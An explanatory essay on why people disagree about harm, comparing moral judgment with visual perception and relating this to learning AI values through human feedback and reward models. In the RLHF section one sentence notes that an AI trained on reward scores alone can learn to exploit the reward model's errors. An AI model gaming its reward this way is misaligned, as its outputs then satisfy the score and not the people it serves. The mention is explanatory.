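# Why people disagree about harm, and what that means for teaching AI human values

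## Moral judgment compared with vision

Two people can hold the same moral principle and still disagree about a particular act because only one of them sees a victim. Early abortion is an example. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, the psychologists Schein and Gray (2018) observe that liberals and conservatives both accept killing mindless cells, such as bacteria, and condemn killing babies, but disagree about a ten-week-old fetus. Someone who sees the fetus as a vulnerable baby will see a victim, while someone who sees an insensate mass of cells will not. People also argue about abortion on other grounds, such as a woman's right to decide what happens to her body, so this difference in perception does not explain the whole dispute. These perceptions can also change. Schein and Gray note that as late as 1971, evangelical Christians believed that life begins at birth, whereas they now believe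 that it begins at conception.

Seeing someone as a victim involves some guesswork, since nobody can feel another person's pain. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues describe a marketing company's chief executive who posted a photograph of himself crying in 2022 after laying off two employees. Many people online replied that he was not really suffering, even though they could see his tears. Psychologists use "perceived harm" to mean how strongly an act seems, to the person judging it, to involve someone intentionally damaging someone vulnerable.

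Psychologists have used vision as a model for this kind of disagreement, and AI researchers have also used it since 2019. Developers teach AI systems what is good and bad partly from people's judgments, so it matters whether those judgments share one scale or come from people who see different things.

### The three parts of the analogy

In *The Visual Guide to Morality*, Schein, Hester and Gray (2016) proposed that vision may be the best analogy for moral judgment. They reviewed similarities between the two in experience, variability and mechanism.

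The psychologists claim that seeing and making moral judgments both feel automatic, durable and objective. Someone who looks at a lemon sees that it is yellow without having to work it out. The lemon keeps looking yellow, and the color seems to belong to the lemon rather than to the viewer. By analogy, people see cruelty in an act in much the same way. The psychologists use "moral perception" to mean this fast, unreasoned impression that an act is wrong or harmful.

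The automatic part has good experimental support, at least for scenes people can see. In *Moral thin-slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2024) showed people images of social interactions for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers reliably identified the moral transgressions, and their answers were surprisingly close to those given with no time limit. Across four studies, De Freitas and Hafri traced this ability to two things that viewers extract quickly and independently: who is acting on whom, and how much harm the act does. Earlier research had relied almost entirely on short written stories, in which the writer has already told the reader who did what. Images are also limited, because some harms, such as a fraudulent contract, have no visible form.

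To support the comparison on durability and objectivity, Schein and Gray cite earlier studies in which people held moral judgments with deeper conviction than other judgments, were often less willing to compromise on them, and regarded them as more objective and universal. *The Importance of Moral Construal* reports three experiments that partly fit the analogy. People who considered actions in moral terms evaluated them faster, more extremely and more universally than people who considered the same actions in non-moral terms. But people could also deliberately adopt either view, as they can with certain ambiguous drawings but not with the color of a lemon. Moral impressions may therefore be automatic only once a person has taken the act to be a moral matter.

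In the second part of the analogy, Schein and colleagues write that vision and morality both vary with biology, culture and situation, even though both feel objective. Color blindness is a biological difference in vision, and the same paint looks different at noon and at dusk. In 2015, some viewers of a photograph of a dress saw blue and black, while others saw white and gold.

Moral differences between cultures are easy to document. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a comparison of students from 41 cultural groups. The groups agreed on most of the moral hierarchy, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom, but split over the middle. Only 21 of them placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Schein and Gray explain this uneven agreement by how clear the harm is. People almost everywhere condemn murder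 and abuse, where the harm is obvious, but disagree about prostitution, censorship and taxation, where it is ambiguous. Vision is similar in that viewers seldom disagree about clear cases, such as the color of a fire engine in daylight.

Schein and colleagues call it a paradox that an experience can feel objective and yet differ from culture to culture. They explain it with the third part of the analogy, mechanism. They hold that the mind constructs both what people see and what they judge by flexibly combining more basic ingredients. This view is called constructionism. Schein and Gray illustrate it with a comparison from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Croissants, scones and pancakes look and taste different, but bakers make all of them from different combinations of the same few ingredients, such as flour, sugar, baking powder and salt. In Schein and Gray's own theory of dyadic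 morality, the ingredients of moral judgment are a broken norm, negative feeling and perceived harm.

Constructionism would resolve the paradox by holding that the perceiver is aware of the finished impression but not of its assembly, so it feels like a plain fact about the act. Impressions differ because their ingredients differ from person to person. Schein and colleagues describe the shared mechanism by three features: Gestalt, combination and coherence. In the psychology of perception, a Gestalt is something people take in as a whole, as they see a face rather than two eyes, a nose and a mouth.

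This is the most disputed part of the analogy. Moral foundations theory, the main rival to Schein and Gray's account, traces moral judgment to several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. De Freitas and Hafri point out that its supporters also think moral judgment is fast and intuitive. The speed of a judgment therefore does not show whether one process or several produced it.

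*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that people make moral and perceptual choices through similar computations, with some overlap in neural activity, but that the wider patterns of brain activation and connectivity differ. The similarity may be one reason moral matters sometimes feel like matters of fact, though this is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

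Philosophers who write about "moral perception" ask a different question, whether anyone can literally perceive that an act is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, the thesis is that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs directly, without inference. Someone who comes home and finds a stranger hurting an elderly person for entertainment would then be justified by sight alone in believing that the act is wrong. Critics object that wrongness has no look of its own and cannot act on the senses as shapes and colors do. Pekka Väyrynen, whose argument the encyclopedia summarizes, thinks that observers perceive only non-moral features and then, out of habit, make an inference without noticing it. He compares them to a wine connoisseur who says that he can taste fineness itself, whereas a wine maker reports only the qualities that make a wine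 fine. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, replies to doubters in general that nobody should expect moral perception to be exactly like seeing everyday objects in normal light. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, defend a more modest thesis, that perceptual attention is sensitive to the features that make a moral difference. In a case they borrow from Laurence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands with two shopping bags. John is aware of the woman, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. The psychologists' analogy does not depend on who is right in this debate, because it concerns how moral judgments arise and what it is like to have them, and it could hold even if there were no moral facts to perceive.

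### Value learning

*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) brought the analogy into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. It cited the 2016 review for the point that moral judgment varies in the way visual perception does, and argued that an AI's utility function, the rule that scores its possible actions and their outcomes, must take account of who is judging.

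A value function is any rule that gives each outcome or act a number for how good it is, and a utility function is one kind of value function. People can write such a rule by hand, as Aliman and Kester proposed, but human values are hard to spell out. The alternative is value learning, in which developers infer what people value from their choices, ratings or other behavior.

The best-known method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. They show people, called raters, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In one example, the question is whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma." The other is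 Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, with a recommendation to check a current source. The rater preferred the second.

For people giving feedback, choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and many of the qualities developers want, such as politeness or harmlessness, have no single correct example to copy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that comparisons help with the inconsistency that arises when people assign reward values themselves.

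From many such comparisons developers fit a reward model, a value function that predicts which output people prefer. It gives each answer a score, written r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. If A is one point ahead, the formula gives it about a 73 percent chance, and two points ahead, about 88 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Developers often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with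 one that outputs a single number. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has read.

The last step is to train the AI on those scores. The AI produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation, and an AI trained on its score alone can learn to exploit its errors. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, leave out the separate reward model and fit the AI directly to the comparisons.

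The formula contains a score for each answer but no term for the rater, so the reward model gives an answer one score no matter who judges it. This matters little when raters see the same thing, but they may see different things in a joke the AI writes about the Bible. One rater regards the Bible as just a book and sees no victim, while another believes, as Womick and colleagues say many people do, that God can be mistreated.

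Sources differ on what such a score represents. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes the purpose of the training as encoding "human values," with the quotation marks in the original. *Deep Learning for Physicists* states more specifically that a high reward means most people think the response is good. But the majority's view can poorly represent the others' views if the others are seeing something different and not just making mistakes. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people rate the harmfulness of prompts to AI systems, found that much of the disagreement was systematic and depended on the combination of who the raters were and what kind of harm the prompt involved.

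A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it is built on. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading openly released reward models and found that their values differed according to this base model. Those built on Llama, Meta's family of models, favored words related to agency, roughly achievement and control. Those built on Google's Gemma favored communion, roughly warmth and connection to others. The difference remained when the comparison data and training procedure were identical. The scores therefore come partly from raters and partly from text that other people wrote for other purposes, so if perceivers differ, it is unclear whose perception the value function describes.

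## How people come to see the same image differently

People who looked at the photograph of the dress on the same screen received the same light from it but saw different colors. Aston, Denisova and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* (2020) that the colors people see depend on an object's surface, the light falling on it and the viewer's visual system. A white cloth in bluish light and a bluish cloth in white light can send the same wavelengths to the eye, so the brain has to estimate the lighting to tell them apart.

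### Perception as inference

The brain usually estimates the color of the light well. A white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish lamp, although it reflects different light each time. Vision scientists call this color constancy, and they explain it by saying that the brain discounts the color of the light, roughly by subtracting it from what the eye receives. When an image gives little sign of what the light is like, the brain has to rely on a prior, which is what a perceiver takes to be likely before getting evidence about the present case. *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph* (Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway, 2015) describes a perceived color as the visual system's best guess, given the sense data and an internal model of the world.

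Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine a prior with evidence. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If something has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

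Suppose two people look at a picture of a scene lit by either daylight or a lamp. Before seeing it, the first viewer puts the probability of daylight at 0.8, and the second puts it at 0.3. The table shows the probability of daylight for each viewer after seeing each of three different images.

| What the image shows | Likelihood ratio for daylight | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
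| Nothing about the light | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A cue that favors daylight 20 to 1 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| A cue that favors a lamp 20 to 1 | 1/20 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With the uninformative image, each viewer keeps their prior. The first assumes daylight, discounts some blue, and sees the objects as whiter and more golden. The second assumes a lamp, discounts some yellow, and sees them as bluer. If the image also shows a strip of bright sky through a window, and such a strip is 20 times as likely in a daylit scene as in a lamplit one, the first viewer's odds of daylight rise from 4 to 80 and the second's from 3/7 to about 8.6, so both see a scene in daylight. A much weaker cue would also have made them agree, since anything that favors daylight by more than 7 to 3 raises the second viewer's probability of daylight above one half.

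A strong cue does not always produce agreement. Someone who gave daylight a prior probability of only 0.01 would raise it to only about 0.17 after seeing the same cue. To agree, the viewers must also interpret the cue in the same way. If one of them takes the strip of sky for a painted backdrop, that person learns nothing from it about the light, and the original disagreement remains.

Bayes' rule models what the brain achieves, but viewers are not aware of any such calculation. They see one definite color, not a dress that is 80 percent white, with no sign of how much guesswork went into it. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, think the photograph caused such surprise because observers do not realize how far their color judgments depend on assumptions about the light, so they do not expect anyone to see other colors.

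### The dress

Cecilia Bleasdale took the photograph with her phone in an English shop at dusk on a February afternoon. The dress was blue and black, but its pixels in the photograph, viewed in isolation, are blue and brown. According to *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (Wallisch, 2017), the upper part of the picture suggests daylight and the lower part artificial light.

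Lafer-Sousa and her colleagues asked 1,401 people to name the two colors in their own words. Blue and black was the answer of 57 percent, white and gold of 30 percent, and blue and brown of 11 percent, while 2 percent said something else. The 313 people who had never seen the photograph before answered much like the others. To check whether people were just using different words for the same experience, the researchers also had them pick matching colors from a full range. People who said white and gold picked lighter colors of a different hue, and the choices fell into three clusters matching the three main descriptions. Differences between screens do not explain the result, because 53 participants used one calibrated display in a laboratory and disagreed in the same way.

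The researchers then cut the dress out of the photograph and placed it on a model in two artificial scenes, one in bluish light and the other in yellowish light. Most people now saw white and gold in the bluish scene and blue and black in the yellowish one, as expected from the lighting, whatever they had seen in the original. Much as in the daylight example, a clear cue overrode different priors. Because the dress was physically identical in both scenes and only the surroundings changed, this is also good evidence that the apparent light affects the color people see.

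It does not explain why people differed over the original photograph. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested that some people expect bluish light, such as daylight, while others expect yellowish light, such as a lamp's. Alternatively, they suggested, everyone might have similar expectations about light but different ones about something else, such as the material. More people said they saw white and gold when the image was larger and showed more of the fabric, and fewer did when it was blurred.

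Wallisch tested the lighting explanation with online surveys of 13,417 people, one begun in March 2015 and the other a year later. When asked what they saw when they first looked at the image, 59 percent of people in the first survey recalled white and gold and 27 percent black and blue. In the second, the figures were 56 and 31 percent. The earlier study had found the opposite majority. Differences in method may explain part of the reversal. Wallisch relied on people's memories of a first look on all sorts of devices, whereas Lafer-Sousa and her colleagues showed the picture at about a third of its original size, which favored blue and black.

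Viewers' beliefs about the light predicted the colors they reported well. Shadows are bluish, so a viewer who assumes the dress is in shadow should discount blue and see white and gold. People who believed the dress was in shadow reported white and gold more often than people who believed it was not, by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. People who believed the light was natural also reported white and gold more often. But people already knew which colors they had seen when they answered, so the colors may have shaped their beliefs about the light. Someone who sees a white dress in a photograph with bluish pixels may conclude afterward that it must have been in shadow.

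Sleeping habits are less open to this objection, because looking at the dress doesn't change when people get up. Wallisch reasoned that early risers get more daylight over their lives and night owls more artificial light. As he predicted, early risers were more likely than night owls to see white and gold, and the difference was larger among people who described themselves as strongly one type or the other. Night owls also more often assumed that the dress was in artificial light. This evidence is indirect, because he did not measure the light people had actually lived in.

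Other predictors were weaker. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that women saw white and gold somewhat more often than men, but in Wallisch's larger sample the difference was small and unreliable. Wallisch also cites a twin study that attributed about a third of the variation to genes. *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* lists other possible explanations, including differences in how people perceive blue and yellow. Expectations about light are a well-supported part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

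People cannot change a prior of this kind at will. Those who see the dress as white and gold usually still do after learning that the real one is blue and black. But perceptions do sometimes change. Among people in the 2015 study who had seen the photograph before, 45 percent said that the colors had switched at some point. When the researchers retested 28 people a few days later, three gave a different answer. In Wallisch's first survey, most of those who had switched had gone from white and gold to blue and black.

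### Crocs and socks

To test whether this explanation applied to more than one photograph, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, tried to produce the same kind of disagreement on purpose. They photographed pink and mint-green Crocs, a brand of plastic clog, against a black background that gave no hint about the light. They lit the shoes with colored light chosen to cancel the color of the plastic. For example, pink Crocs under the right green light reflect something close to gray. The person in the photographs also wore white tube socks, which took on the color of the light.

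The socks are the only clue to the color of the light. Someone who expects tube socks to be white will treat a greenish sock as evidence of green light, discount the green, and see a pink shoe. Someone without that expectation may think the sock itself is green, learn nothing about the light from it, and see the shoe as gray or green, close to the color of its pixels. In Bayesian terms, the two viewers assign different likelihood ratios to the same cue because they have different priors about socks.

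Wallisch and Karlovich recruited people through Twitter and Facebook and kept answers from 5,762 of them. Under ordinary light, about 98 percent agreed that the pink Crocs were pink and the mint ones green. People agreed much less under colored light. The most evenly divided image showed pink Crocs that 40 percent of people saw as green, while more than 10 percent chose each of pink, gray and beige.

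The color people saw in the socks was by far the best predictor of the color they saw in the shoes. People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see the shoes in that image as pink. This doesn't show that one perception caused the other, because a viewer who has somehow registered the green light will correct both the socks and the shoes, so the two answers may be parts of a single impression. Wallisch and Karlovich acknowledge that they still need to test the shoes with socks that do not reflect the colored light. They did ask whether people wore socks like those in the image, which is a more independent measure of experience. Wearers were more likely to see white socks and pink shoes, but the effect was too small for Wallisch and Karlovich to say that they understood where the expectation comes from.

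The priors were also narrow, and no single one explained how a person saw every ambiguous image. Almost 90 percent of the people who saw the pink Crocs as pink also saw pink in "the sneaker," another ambiguous photograph from the internet, compared with just over 10 percent of those who saw the Crocs as green. Yet how people saw the Crocs barely predicted how they saw the dress. Wallisch and Karlovich suggest that expectations about fabric matter for the shoes and expectations about daylight matter for the dress.

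The researchers extend these results to disagreement of every kind. They think substantial uncertainty combined with diverging priors produces polarized disagreement, and that people who want to resolve a conflict should look at the assumptions behind it instead of the disagreement itself. They apply this to politics, where they think news and social media give different groups different priors.

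Their data strongly support the first ingredient, uncertainty. The same viewers nearly all agreed on the color of the same shoes until the researchers changed the light, and then they split among four answers. The evidence for diverging priors is correlational, and the link between those priors and past experience is weak. Neither study tested the extension to politics, since both asked only about colors. An experiment that tested both colored dots and ethical judgments bears on it more directly. Political opponents also differ in what they want, whereas people can disagree about the color of a shoe without having a stake in the answer.

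### Culture and visual illusions

People who disagreed about the dress often came from the same country or even the same family. Schein and colleagues, who compare vision with morality, also claim that both vary between cultures, though whether vision does is disputed.

For decades the standard example was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads that open outward. The second line looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed such drawings to nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures. American students were highly susceptible, while some groups, such as the San of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion. Segall's team attributed the difference to growing up among rectangular buildings, which they thought taught people to read such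 angles as the near and far corners of walls and rooms, and so to misjudge the lines.

In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society from which psychologists draw most of their participants. Amir and Firestone give five lines of evidence.

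- **Other animals are susceptible.** Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. Shown the two equal lines, the fish chose the one that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. Pigeons, horses and bearded dragons are among the other animals that have shown the effect.
- **Natural scenes contain the same pattern.** Howe and Purves scanned landscapes with a laser to measure the real size of whatever appeared in each part of an image. Where the image matched the line with reversed arrowheads, the object behind it was more likely to be long. Scenes with buildings showed the pattern no more strongly than scenes of grass and trees.
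- **The drawing does not need straight lines or corners.** The illusion also works with semicircles, with nothing but dots, and with faces turned toward or away from each other.
- **People can feel it.** Blindfolded participants traced raised versions of the lines with a finger. One line had to be about 30 percent longer than the other before the two seemed equal, compared with 28 percent by sight.
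- **It does not depend on a history of seeing.** Children who were born blind and gained their sight through surgery are susceptible soon afterward, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. An older report on a man who regained his sight after fifty years had pointed the other way.

The cross-cultural data are also less consistent than later accounts suggested. In 1901 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a weaker illusion among Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait than among Europeans. But in 1905 he found the strongest effect of all in two forest peoples of India, the Urális and the Sholagas, who should have shown a weak one according to the carpentry theory. Amir and Firestone add that some of the research involved practices psychologists now reject, such as discarding inconvenient data points. Their case is strongest against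 the claim that people without carpentry do not have the illusion at all. Experience could still strengthen or weaken it somewhat, although they think many of their arguments count against this too.

Kroupin and colleagues have since reported large differences with another image, the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern in which a viewer can find either rectangles or circles. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97 percent of participants from the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96 percent of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw circles first.

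These totals combine people who never found the second shape with people who found it when the researchers asked what else they could see. *What you see reveals where you come from* (blue News, 2025) reports the two separately. In the American and British group, 81 percent saw only rectangles. Of the villagers, 48 percent saw only circles, and another 48 percent saw circles and then rectangles. Namibians who lived in a town were in between, but much closer to the villagers: 19 percent saw only circles, 67 percent saw circles first, and 13 percent saw rectangles first.

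The Himba traditionally live in round huts, and the town has more rectangular buildings, so the order of the three groups fits the idea that people more readily see the shapes they live among. But the cause could be something else, since villagers and city dwellers also differ in schooling, work and how often they look at printed pictures. Literacy, though, seems unlikely to explain differences in illusions generally. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes research in which Huettig and colleagues found no effect of learning to read.

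The Coffer result is compatible with Amir and Firestone's case about the Müller-Lyer illusion, because the Müller-Lyer drawing leads viewers to misjudge a length, while the Coffer pattern tests which of two shapes, both really there, a viewer picks out. According to Scientific American, many psychologists think culture is unlikely to alter basic processes such as detecting lines, contrast and depth, but may well affect attention and what people report. A comparison of Americans and Chinese fits this view. It found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one. But when participants described a picture they had just seen, the Chinese said more about the background and the Americans more about the objects in front.

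Kroupin and colleagues think culture affects more than attention. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a direct reply to Amir and Firestone, reports that city dwellers and rural Namibians differ even in amodal completion, the tendency to see a partly hidden shape as a whole one that continues behind whatever covers it. It also reports differences in the Café wall illusion, in which straight lines between rows of tiles appear to slope. If these results hold up in other rural populations, Kroupin and colleagues are right. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* concludes that what is universal in human vision "remains a wide-open area of research."

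People differ most in what they see when an image supports more than one interpretation, as with the colors of the dress or the shapes in the Coffer pattern. They differ little in clear cases, such as the color of a shoe in ordinary light, and the tendency to misjudge the Müller-Lyer lines is probably part of the visual system that people share. How much culture changes the stages of visual processing in between is still unsettled. As a model for moral judgment, vision therefore supports the idea that people with largely the same perceptual system can reach different conclusions when evidence is limited and their expectations differ. It gives much less support to the idea that people from different cultures perceive the world in fundamentally different ways.

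## How an act comes to look harmful

Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality similarly holds that people make moral judgments using a shared mental template of harm but differ over which acts fit it. An invented verb shows what such a template might contain. When people read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried," they conclude that the man did something immoral, although "gish" means nothing. They know only that he did something to a child on purpose and that she cried.

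Hester, Payne and Gray tested these details in experiments. Participants read sentences that used a made-up verb to describe what someone named John did. The sentences varied whether John "gished Mary" or just "gished", whether he did it intentionally or accidentally, and whether Mary ended up crying or laughing. Participants condemned John more when he had someone to act on, when he acted on purpose, and when Mary cried. They had to answer quickly, with little time for reasoning. Since the verb had no moral meaning, this is good evidence that signs of intention and suffering cause people to see an act as wrong. It doesn't show that people must see harm before they condemn anything, which is the claim other psychologists dispute.

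### The template

Schein and Gray define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, and write it as A → P. The agent, who acts, and the patient, who is acted upon, form a dyad, or pair. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes landslides and accidental falls, which hurt people without anyone intending it. It is also broader, because the patient can be an animal, a soul or a whole society, and the damage can be spiritual.

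Each part of the template comes in degrees. According to Schein and Gray, people judge minds by their agency (the capacity to think and act) and their experience (the capacity to feel). People see both in adult humans, mostly experience in puppies and children, and mostly agency in God and Google. An act should seem worst when a being with a lot of agency clearly damages a being with a lot of experience. People therefore strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old in the face, but not a one-year-old who squashes an ant.

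The causal link between an act and the harm matters too. People think it is worse to poison an allergic opponent by recommending a salad with peanuts in it than to say nothing while he orders it himself. They also condemn a company less for selling a life-saving drug to an intermediary that raises the price than for raising the price directly.

People can't directly observe another person's intentions or pain, and causes are often unclear, so they have to infer all three. What they infer depends partly on their assumptions about who is vulnerable.

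Schein and Gray think people recognize immoral acts in much the way they recognize birds, by comparing them with a typical example rather than a definition. A robin matches the typical bird better than an ostrich does. Similarly, murder and child abuse closely match the template of harm, gossip matches it loosely, and meditating alone on a summer's day hardly matches it at all. The theory predicts that the more harmful an act seems, the more immoral it will seem, so researchers should ask how harmful an act seems and not just whether it is harmful.

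Perceived harm is only one of the theory's three ingredients, along with a broken norm and a negative feeling. Schein and Gray compare them to the heat, oxygen and fuel that a fire needs. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm, in that nobody expects it, but it doesn't upset anyone. An adult who spits in his own soup at a restaurant and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but most people would not put this in the same class as theft. Schein and Gray think that is because the act has no victim.

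The ingredients also affect each other. Negative feeling makes people more likely to see harm, and seeing harm produces negative feeling. This makes the theory hard to test with surveys, because people who dislike an act tend to give it high ratings on every question.

### From harm to wrongness and back

The theory describes two processes. In dyadic comparison, people compare an act with the template, and the more harmful it seems, the more wrong it seems. In dyadic completion, people who already think an act is wrong come to see more harm in it.

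Schein and Gray tested the role of comparison in seven studies published in 2015. In one of them, participants judged as quickly as they could whether each of 60 acts was immoral, harmful or unpleasant. They took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. The more harmful an act was, the faster people classified it as immoral. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, even after the researchers accounted for how unpleasant the acts were in general.

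Participants also answered the question about harm at least as quickly as the question about immorality. That counts against the view that people first condemn an act and only later think of a harm to justify their condemnation. But the response speeds do not show that one judgment causes the other. Murder is also the example of wrongdoing that people have heard most often, so practice alone could make them quick to classify it.

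In another of the studies, 100 people wrote down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. More than 90 percent named something that Schein and Gray counted as harm, such as murder, stealing, adultery or abuse. Piazza and colleagues, who think injustice matters more than harm, object that these acts are also typical injustices, so the answers fit their view equally well.

Through completion, people can supply whichever part of the template is missing. They strengthen the causal link, for example, when they hold a driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry. When people suffer without an obvious cause, as in a natural disaster, others look for an agent and may blame a corporation or God. And when someone breaks a norm without an obvious victim, people tend to see a victim anyway.

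Gray, Schein and Ward studied this last kind of completion in 2014 by having participants think about supposedly harmless wrongs, such as desecrating a Bible, and then look at pictures of children. The participants saw more suffering in the children's faces but not more boredom. In a related study, people who had just read about someone burning an American flag or having sex with a store-bought chicken rated unrelated injuries as more painful. They did not rate Chinese characters as more unpleasant, so the stories had not simply put them in a bad mood. These results show that thinking about wrongdoing brings harm to mind. They are weaker evidence that participants saw a victim in the original act, since the children and the injuries were unrelated to it.

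An experiment by Rottman and colleagues with seven-year-olds supports both processes. The children heard about unfamiliar actions, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Those told that an action was harmful judged it wrong, even three months later. Those told only that it was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm.

Together, the two processes form what Schein and Gray call the dyadic loop. An act that seems somewhat harmful comes to seem somewhat wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray think this can turn a small disagreement between groups into a large one.

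Whether it does so depends on how strong the two links are. Suppose each additional point of perceived harm adds *a* points of wrongness, and each additional point of wrongness adds *b* points of perceived harm. If two groups start one point apart in perceived harm, the loop adds *ab* to the gap, then (*ab*)², and so on. When *ab* is less than 1, the gap ends up at:

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

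If *ab* is 0.5, the gap doubles and then stops growing. If *ab* is 0.8, it grows to five points. If *ab* is 1 or more, it keeps growing until one group reaches the end of the scale. Schein and Gray think the mind adjusts both judgments at once, not in steps, but the judgments would settle at the same point either way. The experiments support a link in each direction, but they don't show whether the links are strong enough to drive groups far apart.

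The evidence for the loop in whole societies is mainly historical. People in the ancient world tolerated masturbation and sometimes celebrated it. In the early 1700s an anonymous pamphlet called *Onania* described its supposedly frightful consequences, and a moral panic followed. In the next century Dr. Kellogg, of the cereal company, repeated the claim that masturbation had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox. Condemnation faded in the twentieth century as sex became more normal to discuss and people became aware of the harm shaming does. Beliefs about harm and moral condemnation rose and fell together, but a case like this can't show how much each contributed to the other.

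### Moral foundations theory

The main rival theory began with interviews by the anthropologist Richard Shweder. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) recounts how he asked people in Chicago and Brahmins in India about their moral values. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. Shweder concluded that morality includes three clusters of values: an "ethics of autonomy" concerned with individual rights, an "ethics of divinity" concerned with sanctity, sin and pollution, and a third cluster concerned with the community.

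Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues combined this finding with evolutionary psychology. According to their moral foundations theory, evolution prepared people to have at least five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt has compared these foundations to taste buds, which respond to different things in food. Each foundation had its own original purpose. Purity, for example, began as a defense against poisonous food and disease-carrying corpses, and later extended to sexual and religious matters. Cultures and political groups build on the foundations differently. Conservatives, for instance, tend to give more moral importance to obeying authority than liberals do.

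The story of the son and the chicken fits both theories. The Brahmins believed eating the chicken would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, so in their view the act had a victim. But they also spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body, which sounds like a concern with purity itself.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. In a reply to Schein and Gray on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto accepted that judgments about harm are more common than judgments based on the other foundations, certainly in Western cultures. They admitted that their own earlier work had sometimes given the impression that all the foundations were equally important. They also accepted dyadic completion, but rejected the claim that all moral judgments come down to harm.

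### Harmless wrongs

In a well-known study from 2000, Haidt and his colleagues looked for acts that people condemn without seeing any harm in them. Such acts would disprove the claim that people see harm in every act they condemn. Participants heard a story, designed to exclude any harm, about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex in secret. They condemned the act anyway. When they gave a reason, the experimenter pointed out that the story ruled it out. If they mentioned the risk of deformed children, for example, the experimenter reminded them that the siblings had used contraception. Eventually participants ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people condemn such acts by intuition and look for reasons afterward.

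Schein and Gray reply that the researchers had decided for the participants that the act was harmless. They compare the participants to someone afraid of flying. You could persuade them that flying is safe, and they would still be afraid because it feels dangerous. If you then asked them to explain the fear without mentioning danger, they would have nothing to say, but danger would still be the reason for it.

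Royzman and colleagues repeated the study in 2015 and asked participants how believable it was that sex between the siblings would have no bad consequences. Participants didn't believe it, and in individual interviews they still doubted it after the researchers argued that the act was harmless.

An earlier study, from 1993, also asked adults in Philadelphia and Brazil about victims. Of these participants, 64 percent thought that consensual incest between siblings deserved punishment, and 59 percent identified someone it hurt. Schein and Gray emphasize how close the two figures are. But at least 5 percent of the participants must have wanted punishment without naming a victim, and the real share could be much larger, because the people who wanted punishment may not have been the same people who named victims.

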